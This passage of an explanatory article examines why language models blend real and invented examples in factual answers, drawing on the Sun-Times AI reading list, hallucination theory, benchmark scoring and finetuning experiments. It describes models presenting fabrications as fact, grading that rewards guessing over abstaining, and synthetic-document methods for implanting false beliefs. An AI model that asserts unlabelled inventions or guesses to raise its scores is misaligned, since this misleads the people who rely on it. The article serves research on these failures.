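# Why language models blend real and hypothetical examples in factual answers, and how that affects trust

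## What does it mean for a factual answer to blend real and invented examples?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that produces text after training on a very large body of writing. When people ask these models factual questions, the answers tend to include examples, such as cities that tried a policy or books on a theme. A single answer can include real examples, real examples with wrong details, and examples the model made up. Researchers call a plausible statement presented as fact a hallucination if it is false or has no support. A blended answer presents hallucinations and true statements in the same tone, so readers can't tell them apart by the wording. Research so far has mostly studied error rates, fabricated references and users' trust, and much less how real and invented examples mix within an answer.

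One well-documented example is the "Summer reading list for 2025" that the Chicago Sun-Times published on Sunday, May 18, 2025. It listed fifteen books, each with a short description and attributed to a real author. CBS News, in *"Summer reading list" with AI-generated titles of books that don't exist*, checked each title and found that five of the books exist and ten do not. NPR reported the same count in *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* (2025).

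The invented entries contained a fair amount of true information. Rebecca Makkai did write *The Great Believers*, but the list gives her next book as a climate novel called *Boiling Point*, when it was actually *I Have Some Questions for You*. 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* (2025) quotes the entry for a nonexistent Andy Weir novel, which begins "another science-driven thriller". The word "another" refers to thrillers that Weir really published. The five real books, including *Atonement* and *Dandelion Wine*, came last, so anyone who checked only the bottom of the page would have found that every title existed.

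Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, used AI to assemble the supplement for King Features, a syndicate that supplies ready-made features to newspapers. He admitted that he had not checked the output, and the syndicate fired him (Fortune, 2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer had run the same supplement three days before the Sun-Times. The Inquirer reported in *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025) that 404 Media had also found problems in an article on hammocks, which cited journal references that were apparently fictitious or could not be traced. A reference librarian told 404 Media that patrons at one library asked for the nonexistent novels over the summer. Court filings and consultants' reports have also mixed real and invented material, with more serious consequences.

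### Four kinds of item

Suppose someone asks a model how cities have used congestion charges, which are fees for driving into a busy area. The answer below is an invented example, not real model output.

> I found six cities that charge drivers to enter a busy area, counting only schemes that went into operation. London has charged drivers in its centre since 2003. Stockholm made its charge permanent in 2007, after a trial. Singapore started in 1975. Milan has run its Area C scheme since 2012. Manchester has had a peak-hour charge since 2009. Port Ellery has charged drivers entering its harbour district since 2011.

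The first four cases are true. Transport for London's *Changes to the Congestion Charge scheme* (2026) dates the London charge to February 2003. Stockholm ran a seven-month trial in 2006 and made the charge permanent on August 1, 2007. Singapore's original scheme began in 1975, and an electronic one replaced it in 1998. Milan's Area C replaced an earlier pollution charge in 2012.

Port Ellery is an invented place, while Manchester is a real city where a congestion charge was proposed, but the constructed answer's statement about Manchester is false. In December 2008, Greater Manchester voters rejected a £3 billion package of transport measures tied to the charge, by 812,815 votes to 218,860 (79 to 21 per cent), according to the motoring magazine Evo. *Voting on Sustainable Transport* (Sherriff, 2014) examines the campaign. Even a yes vote would not have produced a charge in 2009, because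 the plan set the start no earlier than 2013, according to the news report *Manchester rejects congestion charge proposal* (2008). The plan was for a peak-time charge, so "peak-hour" in the constructed answer correctly describes the proposal, although the scheme never ran.

| Kind of item | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded claim | A claim that identifiable evidence supports: a document, a tool result or a reliable public source | London has charged drivers since 2003 |
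| False detail | A wrong statement about a real thing | Manchester has had a charge since 2009 |
| Labelled hypothetical | An invented item that the text openly marks as invented | "Suppose a harbour town, call it Port Ellery, charged drivers at its gates" |
| Unlabelled invention | An invented item presented as if it were real | Port Ellery has charged drivers since 2011 |

Being grounded is a different property from being true. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, set out the difference formally. Let R be a set of reference answers and c a single claim in a model's answer. Write R ⊨ c if R gives sufficient evidence for c, and R ⊨ ¬c if R contradicts it. Two tests are then possible:

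- Reference faithfulness: the answer fails if it contains any claim c for which R ⊨ c does not hold.
- Factual correctness: the answer fails only if it contains a claim c for which R ⊨ ¬c, or a specific claim (a date, a name, a number) that is untrue.

Suppose the reference is one sentence stating that London and Stockholm charge drivers. The claim "London has charged drivers since 2003" then fails the faithfulness test because the reference gives no date, but passes the correctness test because the date is right. A true claim can therefore count as ungrounded if the reference contains too little information. The definition in the table avoids most of this problem by accepting any reliable public source as evidence, though the search takes longer.

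Inventions are also harder to catch than false details. For Manchester, R ⊨ ¬c holds once R includes a report of the referendum. For Port Ellery no such document exists, because nobody publishes a page recording that an imaginary town has no congestion charge. A checker can only search, find nothing, and at some point decide that the lack of results is conclusive. Evidence against an invention tends to appear only after somebody has noticed it. For example, CBS News reported that the novelist Min Jin Lee wrote on X that she had not written a novel called *Nightshade Market* and would not be writing one.

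It can be hard to tell a false detail from an invention. One of the ten titles in the reading list was *Hurricane Season* by Brit Bennett, a story of family tensions as a storm approaches. Book and Film Globe's *These Aren't the Books You're Looking For* pointed out that there is a real novel called *Hurricane Season*, by Fernanda Melchor. The entry could therefore be a real book with the wrong author or an invented book with a borrowed title. A practical test is whether correcting the error leaves a true statement. An editor can correct the Manchester sentence and still have a true sentence about Manchester, though it no longer belongs in a list of working schemes. Changing the author of *Hurricane Season* would leave the description of a different book, so the whole entry has to go. By that test it is an invention, which agrees with the count of ten. Port Ellery is also an invention, because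 no correction could make the example true.

### When an invented example is legitimate

Plenty of honest writing contains invented examples. A law teacher can ask whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers a bicycle without having a real park in mind. The teacher is testing how far the rule reaches, and the answer depends on the rule's wording and purpose. Judges put imaginary cases to lawyers in court for the same reason. A mathematics problem about two trains leaving two stations at noon can also use invented trains and times.

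In all of these, the example shows what follows from a rule or how a calculation works, but it cannot show that something happened or how often. Port Ellery is a problem in the answer above because the question was how cities *have used* congestion charges, and an imaginary city is not evidence of that. Port Ellery would have been a suitable example if the question had been how a cordon charge works, provided the reader knew the city was imaginary.

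Writers mark invented examples in several ways. The plainest is an opening word or phrase such as "suppose", "imagine" or "for illustration". Stock names can also signal that an example is invented, such as Acme for a company in a contract-law exercise or Alice and Bob in a cryptography textbook. These names work only if the reader already knows the convention, and they are not fully reliable, since courts also use "John Doe" for real people whose names they withhold. "Port Ellery" looks like an ordinary English place name, so without a word like "suppose" before it, readers have no conventional sign that it is invented.

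The AI company Anthropic makes a related distinction between sincere and performative assertions in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. A sincere assertion is a genuine first-person claim that something is true, while a performative assertion is one that "both speakers know" is not a direct expression of the speaker's own views. Anthropic applies its honesty norms only to sincere assertions, so false sentences are not lies when a user has asked Claude to brainstorm, write a persuasive essay, play a role or write fiction.

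Whether an invented example misleads depends on whether the writer and reader both understand that it isn't a factual claim. Context can sometimes make this clear without a label. In Anthropic's example, a user asks what a tarot card means, and Claude can explain the card without endorsing tarot. But someone who asks what cities have done expects real cities, so an invented one counts as a sincere assertion unless the text marks it as invented. A label at the top of an answer doesn't settle which of the later examples are real. If an answer opens with one imaginary town "for illustration" and goes on to London and Stockholm, a reader may reasonably wonder whether the details about those cities are also invented.

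Text can also reach new readers who don't know that its examples are invented. For example, a page designer might ask a model for fifteen imaginary book titles to fill a mock-up. The titles are performative because the designer asked for invented ones. If the mock-up then goes to print by mistake, several hundred thousand readers take the same titles as sincere claims that the books exist.

Anthropic's distinction is a norm for one company's models, not a finding about how they behave. On the document's web page, Anthropic concedes that Claude's behavior might not always live up to it. The distinction is still useful because it locates the fault in presenting an unlabelled invention where a reader expects a sincere claim, rather than in inventing at all.

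### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again. In symbols, the probability of a text made of tokens x₁ to xₙ is a product of such steps:

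p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". Each token depends on the ones before it, and on numerical settings inside the model called parameters.

Training sets a model's parameters in two broad stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a huge amount of text and adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The text includes news reports and encyclopedias, but also novels, exam questions and satire. In post-training, the developer trains the model further using sample answers, people's ratings of answers and automatic checks. Post-training turns a program that continues any text into an assistant that responds to questions.

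When a well-trained model completes "London has charged drivers in its centre since", it puts most of the probability on 2003, because many documents give that year. No year correctly completes "Manchester has had a peak-hour charge since", because Manchester has never had one. The probabilities of the possible next tokens still add up to one, though, and the model still picks a token. It uses the same procedure in both cases, and the false sentence looks like the true one.

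Many products add retrieval, in which software searches the web or a collection of documents and places what it finds in the model's input. This helps most with facts that are rare or recent. London's daily congestion charge rose from £15 to £18 on January 2, 2026, and a model whose training text ended before the change can only get the new figure from its input. But the model still generates the answer token by token, and Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, observes that hallucinations persist even with retrieval. The paper cites a case from February 2025 in which Google's AI Overview, a summary that appears above search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The statement came from a real document, but the summary left out any sign that the author was joking.

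An agent is a system in which the model also issues commands, such as searches or code, and receives the results, often over many steps before it answers. The surrounding software can log every step.

In all of these arrangements, the model outputs a string of tokens, and ordinary generated text has no field for the source of each claim, as a well-kept spreadsheet might. A sentence about London may reflect thousands of training documents or a single retrieved page, but it looks the same as a sentence about Port Ellery, which reflects no document about any such place. Shao notes that outsiders know little about what data developers use or how those data shape a model, which makes it hard to trace an output back to its cause. Developers can record sources separately by attaching links to retrieved pages or saving an agent's log. A reference that the model writes itself doesn't give the same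 assurance, because it is also generated text, as the hammock article's untraceable journals suggest. Similarly, the congestion-charge answer begins "I looked for cities that charge drivers", but only a log could establish whether any search took place.

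## Why does training produce invented items in the same voice as real ones?

A model learns the style of factual sentences from every document that contains them, but it can learn a particular fact only from documents that state it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) develops a mathematical argument from this difference and adds another about how developers score their models.

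*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) opens with a question about Adam Tauman Kalai himself. He and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title for the real dissertation, and the wrong year. ChatGPT dated it to 2002 at Carnegie Mellon, DeepSeek to 2005 at Harvard and Llama to 2007 at MIT.

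### Generating text and judging it

Models repeat some of the mistakes in their training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model will make errors even if its training text contains none.

Take all plausible texts and divide them into valid texts, V, and errors, E. Write p̂(x) for the probability that the model generates text x. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to E. Now imagine an exam in which every question is "Is this text valid?" Half the items are valid texts, which appear as often as they do in the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this exam by a simple rule: answer yes if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise answer no. Call its share of wrong answers err_iiv, for "is it valid". The theorem is then:

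err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the cutoff and the share of genuine text that those texts make up.

The factor of 2 comes from the design of the exam, where any one error appears with probability 1/(2|E|). The model wrongly accepts an error only if it generates that error with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as often as it appears in the exam. The model can also fail by giving valid texts such low probabilities that it rejects them. If it is calibrated, it still gives the low-probability texts, as a group, a total probability close to their share of genuine text. The valid texts in that group can account for only a little of this total, so most of it goes to errors.

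The bound is very tight for a birthday that never appears in the training text. Suppose the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the cutoff of 1/364, so the model answers no to every item. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half the exam, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both of which round to 99.7%.

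Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the texts above the cutoff, multiplying all their probabilities by one constant would improve its predictions, and training tends to find such simple improvements. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large if most of the training text gives the dates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain. The proof applies to pretrained models, which imitate their training text. Post-training can move a model away from that imitation.

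### Facts that appear only once

Arbitrary facts are the clearest case in which a model can't tell valid text from invalid text. No rule connects a person's name to a birthday, so a model can't infer the date if it wasn't in its training data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) first tied the hallucination rate to the number of such facts, and the newer work extends the result to questions and abstention.

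Both rely on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Count the things that appear exactly once in a sample and divide by the size of the sample. The result estimates the chance that the next observation will be something new. If a birdwatcher logs 100 sightings and 20 of them are of species that appear only once in the log, the next bird has about a 20% chance of being a new species. For facts, Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, sr. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining text, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The full bound is:

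err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples and |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question. With 364 wrong dates and 100 million examples, the two middle terms come to about 0.02. A singleton rate of 20% then implies an error rate of at least 18%, minus any miscalibration. The bound holds with at least 99% probability. Kalai and colleagues also prove that there is a calibrated learning method with an error rate barely above the singleton rate, so no general argument could raise the bound by much.

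The theorem uses the number of facts that appear only once in the training text to estimate how many facts the text missed. A model can only guess or abstain on the missing facts. The theorem does not imply that a model gets every once-seen fact wrong, since it may well memorise a date from a single obituary.

Answers mix real and invented items because answering a question about the world usually takes both well-covered and badly covered facts. Country capitals and Einstein's birthday appear in so many documents that models rarely get them wrong, but a date from an obituary or the notes of a town meeting may appear once or not at all. An answer on congestion charges may give the well-known year London's charge began alongside a guessed year for a small scheme that only one local newspaper reported.

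A model that guesses a fact doesn't have to guess the wording around it, because training text repeats the same styles. Kalai and colleagues list grammar, spelling and politeness among the patterns that models learn with few errors. A phrase like "has charged drivers since" is a similar pattern, and every document about a road charge helps to teach it. People who write down a date also tend to have known it or looked it up, so most dates in the training text are stated confidently. Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text wouldn't be enough, since the proof still holds when the text contains many of them. The 2025 preprint cites research showing that a model's internal activations carry some information about its accuracy, but predicting the next token doesn't require the model to put that information into words.

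The theory explains less about how real and invented items mix within one answer. It counts a text as an error if it contains any falsehood, so a list of five real cities and one invented city counts the same as a list of six invented cities. The once-seen bound also assumes one correct answer per question, which is true of birthdays but not of "Which cities charge drivers?" *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical follow-up, notes that Kalai and Vempala's version further assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, or at least that none differs from the average by more than a fixed factor. This assumption fits cities poorly, because a congested capital is much more likely to charge drivers than a village is.

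Invented book titles, like those on the Sun-Times reading list, are also hard to explain. Authors, publishers and libraries all repeat titles, so few should appear only once in the training data, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself could be at fault, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Their extreme example of a poor model is the trigram model of the 1980s and 1990s, which chose each word from the two before it. After "completely out of", such a model uses only "out of" to choose the next word, regardless of whether the sentence began with "he" or "she", so it will get "his mind" or "her mind" wrong at least half the time. It remains unclear why a modern network should fail on book titles in particular.

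Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the role of once-seen facts by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it, and trained each model on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, movie, director, genre and year. As the share of once-seen facts rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0 to about 50%. Once such a model has written a director's name, it no longer has access to the title, so it picks a genre from any of that director's films. The resulting blend can be false even though every entry comes from a true record.

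They then finetuned (further trained) four small language models on 10,000 made-up biographies. The models again hallucinated less when fewer biographies appeared only once in the data. In one model, T5-small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by about 40% but made the model less calibrated, a tradeoff consistent with the theory. In two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10%. These results support the predicted link, but the models were small and the facts very uniform, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

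### Why guessing pays

Developers use post-training partly to remove errors left by pretraining, but Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive because of how developers grade models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess therefore never scores worse than abstaining. For example, a model with a 30% chance of being right can expect 0.3 points from a guess and 0 from abstaining.

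If each error loses 3 points, a guess with a 30% chance of being right is worth 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, so abstaining is better. In general, if the chance of being right is p and the penalty is L, guessing beats abstaining when p − (1 − p)L > 0, or p > L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3.

Two older OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns give points per 100 questions.

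| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Points, no penalty | Points, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of 1 point per wrong answer reverses the order by a wide margin.

Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. All four made fewer errors but also lost accuracy, because some discarded answers were right. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61% and Grok 4's from 49% to 36%. A developer who chose by accuracy would reject the safeguard. But with a penalty of 1 point per error, the safeguard improved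 every model's score, and Grok 4's average rose from 0.02 to 0.21 points per question.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential evaluations and found that only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. WildBench uses language models to grade replies to real users on a 10-point scale. A reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Of the ten, WildBench is the most relevant to blended answers because it grades whole replies. Under its scale, a full answer containing an invented case could score higher than an admission that the model has nothing to offer.

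The 0.3-point calculation is for one question with one answer. It applies to lists only if graders give credit for each correct item and don't penalise invented ones, which Kalai and colleagues do not test. They argue that developers effectively optimise benchmark scores throughout their work, including when they choose data and algorithms, and propose evaluations with explicit error penalties. It is harder for people outside the company that trained a particular model to establish how much this pressure contributed to its errors.

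### Novels and made-up cases in the training text

Real training text also includes a lot of fiction. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) describe how novels became a regular part of it. OpenAI trained its first GPT model on BookCorpus, a collection of about seven thousand novels, and Google trained BERT on BookCorpus and English Wikipedia. They also cite Alex Reisner, who found in a count for The Atlantic that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training data for Meta's LLaMA were fiction.

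To isolate what novels add, Roland and So compared a version of BERT trained only on Wikipedia with one trained on Wikipedia and BookCorpus. They found a significant effect on how the model generates characters, and they argue that fiction mainly gives language models the ability to invent plausible people. They draw on the literary scholar Catherine Gallagher, who observed that a character's name seems to refer to an individual but really conveys a type, through hints of region, class or family. "Port Ellery" does the same for a town, by suggesting a harbour in an English-speaking country. However, BERT dates from 2018 and fills in hidden words instead of writing answers, and the study did not measure factual errors. It is a reasonable hypothesis that training on novels also leads models to invent cities in factual answers, but nobody has confirmed it.

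Nonfiction also contains invented material. A medical textbook may open a chapter with a patient who never existed, and a business course may analyse an imaginary manufacturer. Such passages could contribute more to blended answers than novels do, because they place a made-up case among real facts and explain both in the same tone. The only sign that the case is invented may be a line in the preface. Roland and So don't examine this kind of text, and its influence remains conjecture.

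Models can learn about fictional events from the same sort of training that teaches them about real ones. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) generated documents that resemble ordinary web text but describe fictional events, then ran training experiments to study how models memorise facts.

### Finetuning on documents marked as false

Fiction in the training text would be less of a concern if labeling it kept a model from absorbing it as fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested such labels in *Believe It or Not*, a study on implanting false beliefs in models, which is a technique with uses in safety research. In their main method, a language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that all treat a false claim as true, and the researchers then finetune another model on them. Most experiments used Llama 3.3 70B,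 with 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages for each false claim.

The 24 claims ranged from believable news events to what the researchers call egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. "Belief" here means that the model uses the claim in related tasks and defends it when challenged, and that its internal representations of the claim resemble those of true statements. One false story held that traders unconsciously set prices at ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When the researchers asked the finetuned model to improve a trading program, it wrote code using the stock symbols of Apple and Microsoft and based its plan on 2018 research by Dr. Elena Marconi, a character from the false story.

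The researchers then repeated the finetuning with clear signs that the material was false.

| Sign of falsehood | Effect on belief |
|---|---|
| A notice at the top of each document that it is synthetic and meant to make models believe something false | Lower only for egregious claims |
| The same notice, plus an account of which parts are false | Lower only for egregious claims |
| A statement that the document is a fake from "Makebelievistan" | Lower only for egregious claims |
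| A notice inside synthetic chats, in the user's message or the reply | Lower only for egregious claims |
| An instruction to pretend the content is true, at the top of a document | None for egregious claims, weaker for others on at least one test |
| An instruction to pretend the content is true, as a standing instruction in synthetic chats | None for any kind of claim |

For the more plausible claims, an explicit notice made little or no difference. The model could interpret the notices, since it readily identified the documents as false when the researchers asked whether they were trustworthy, but finetuning on the same documents still implanted the claims. Belief was also about as strong whether the documents cited real experts, fictional ones or none.

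Notices inside chats did not stop the model from believing the plausible claims, so chat format alone was not enough. Preventing belief in all the claims took both the chat format and the instruction to pretend. When the researchers removed that instruction for testing, the model answered truthfully again. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training had changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers, though they did not test this directly. A notice at the top of a document is more like the words "a novel" on a title page, and those notices mostly failed to prevent belief.

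Pretraining also works by predicting the next token in documents, so the experiment shows that this kind of training can teach a model a document's content without its disclaimer. It doesn't show how often that happens with ordinary fiction. Belief in a claim usually emerged only after 2,000 to 10,000 documents (1 to 5 million tokens) had reinforced it, and was stronger when the documents agreed. Few novels get such uniform support, and reviews and encyclopedia entries describe the well-known ones as fiction. In its basic form, this narrow finetuning also led models to bring up the implanted subject when answering only distantly related questions.

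Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, lost much of their ability to tell real entities from fictional ones after finetuning on documents about one false fact. They measured how strongly each model favoured "real" over "fictional" when completing a sentence about a named entity. The test covered 24 real entities, famous fictions such as Hogwarts, and names invented for the test, such as the Ondari River. Ordinary pretraining therefore seems to preserve a distinction that concentrated finetuning damages, which is a reason not to assume that novels in the pretraining data have the same effect as the finetuning documents. However, the test prompted models directly about whether each entity was real, and a model can name a city in an answer without first classifying it as real or fictional.

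## Can a model tell which of its own examples are real?

A model that invents an example may still contain information that would identify the example as invented. Each layer of the model turns every token of text into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can search the activations for patterns that differ between real and invented things, or they can ask the model whether something is real. Both methods give some evidence, but much of it reflects how familiar something is, and fictional things can be familiar too.

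### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025, first version November 2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for such patterns in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, small Google models with about 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked the models for facts about them, such as a film's director. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest. Each feature then received a separation score:

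s = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it)

The best features for known names were in the middle layers and worked for all four types. The same was true of the best features for unknown names, which were found by reversing the subtraction. One known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and one unknown-name feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

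These features also influence answers. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, raising the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Raising the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one case it led the model to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The autoencoders were trained on the model before chat training, so chat training apparently made use of a distinction the model had already learned in pretraining.

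That distinction is between what the model can and can't recall. Wikidata mostly lists real players, films and cities, so most of the "unknown" names probably belonged to real things. By this measure, a small town with a working road charge could look the same as Port Ellery.

### How familiarity switches off a refusal

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They found a group of "can't answer" features that appear to be active by default when a user asks a question. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it had no record of him. The name "Michael Jordan" activated features for known people and known answers, which suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly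 random sport.

The mechanism misfired when they asked for one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. The error seems to happen in four steps:

1. The chat format activates the "can't answer" features.
2. Karpathy's name activates some of the known-person and known-answer features, though more weakly than Michael Jordan's does.
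3. Those features suppress the "can't answer" features, even though the model can't reliably name one of his papers.
4. With the refusal out of the way, the model completes the answer with a title that suits a deep learning researcher.

Recognizing the person switched off a refusal that should have depended on whether the model recognized the paper. To check this, the researchers suppressed the known-person and known-answer features, which made the "can't answer" features more active and eventually led the model to refuse. The explanation is still incomplete, because the interventions had to be much stronger than the activations they altered, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

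The Sun-Times reading list fits this pattern because it attached nonexistent titles to familiar authors such as Andy Weir, but nobody has traced the model that produced it. The mechanism explains Port Ellery less well. The user supplied the name in the Batkin and Karpathy tests, and Ferrando and colleagues read their features at the name's last token. When a model invents a name, a signal that depends on the complete name can appear only after the model has written it.

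### Which questions invite invention

The type of fact also matters. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about made-up subjects. For each of 15 relations, they asked 200 questions, such as "Who is the CEO of Dalete Systems?" or "What country is Tedoso Hall in?" The right response was always to decline.

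They expected more invention where a simple formula connects subjects to answers inside the model. Let s be the vector of activations for a subject, such as a landmark, and o the vector for the correct answer, such as its country. For each relation, they used real pairs to fit one matrix W and one vector b:

ô = Ws + b

They then tested the formula on other real pairs. The relation's linearity is the average gain in similarity to the correct answer, where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

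Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

For example, the relation from landmark to country scores 0.94 for linearity, and the relation from company to CEO scores 0.62. A formula that works for nearly any real landmark may also produce a country for an imaginary one. In all four models, the more linear relations had higher rates of invented answers, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. The correlation was also 0.58 in a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters.

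Linearity also predicted what kind of mistake the models made about real subjects. For linear relations, wrong answers were more often real things of the right type, such as naming Nike as the maker of a camera flash mount. For less linear relations, the models more often made up a name, such as "Salomon Menuhin" for the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin.

The evidence is a correlation across only 15 relations. A country may also be easier to guess than a CEO's name because there are far fewer possible answers, regardless of the geometry. Lu and colleagues found that linearity still added information after they controlled for simple measures of this kind, but they could not fully separate the two explanations. They also told the models to answer with a single short phrase, which may have discouraged refusals.

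### Asking whether a name is real or fictional

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, used the real-or-fictional test that Sutradhar and Roger adapted for Qwen3-8B. After a prompt such as "Is the Ondari River real or fictional? It is", the researchers read the probabilities of the next word. For an entity e:

p(e) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

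Sutradhar and Roger averaged p(e) over three wordings and three system prompts (standing instructions to the model). They matched each fictional name with a real one of the same type, such as the Ondari River with the Irrawaddy. Separation is the mean p(e) for the real names minus the mean for the fictional ones, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the model can't tell them apart.

| Fictional names | Version of Qwen3-8B | Mean p, real names | Mean p, fictional names | Separation |
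|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous fiction | Original | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
| Famous fiction | Finetuned on one false fact | 0.988 | 0.063 | 0.925 |
| Invented for the test | Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Invented for the test | Finetuned on one false fact | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |

The finetuned rows are averages over 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents about a different false fact. Separation on the invented names fell from 0.938 to 0.620 because the models gave those names a much higher chance of being real. Their confidence in real things rose slightly. Separation fell less for famous fiction, presumably because many documents describe Hogwarts as fictional and none mention the Ondari River.

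The original model's score is good evidence that even a small model can reject invented names when asked. But the test used only 24 invented names, and some were easy. The "Zathrian Ocean" and the "element vantalium" are easy to reject because the lists of real oceans and elements are short and well known. A plausible harbour town is harder, and the test included few places like that.

Nutter and colleagues found larger losses in bigger models. They finetuned Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B on documents describing an AI model with an unusual habit, such as promoting itself. Separation between real and made-up names fell from 87 to 31 points out of 100 in the Qwen model and from 78 to 23 in the Llama model. On average, the finetuned Qwen models gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. Adding a short tag to the start of every training document prevented much of this damage but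 also weakened the habit the researchers wanted to teach.

They also used a truth probe, a simple classifier trained on activations from true and false statements and applied to statements that something exists. In the original Qwen3-14B, the probe gave real things an average score of 76% and made-up things 45%, a gap of only about 30 points. After finetuning, the score for real things fell to 60% and the score for made-up things rose to 50%. The probe scores changed mainly for real things, whereas the model's answers to the direct question changed mainly because it accepted more made-up things as real. Both measures show the distinction shrinking, but they differ on how it shrank, so they can't both directly reflect what the model treats as real.

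Ordinary products don't go through this kind of finetuning, but the losses show that the distinction can weaken without obvious signs elsewhere. Sutradhar and Roger found that scores on three knowledge and reasoning benchmarks barely changed.

### Does playing a part change what a model represents as true?

A model might assert false things because it is writing as a character who believes them. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether playing such a character changes the model's internal representation of truth. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin, and applied truth probes to false statements the character would have accepted, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light waves. On the probe scale, 0 was the average for ordinary false statements and 1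 was the average for true ones.

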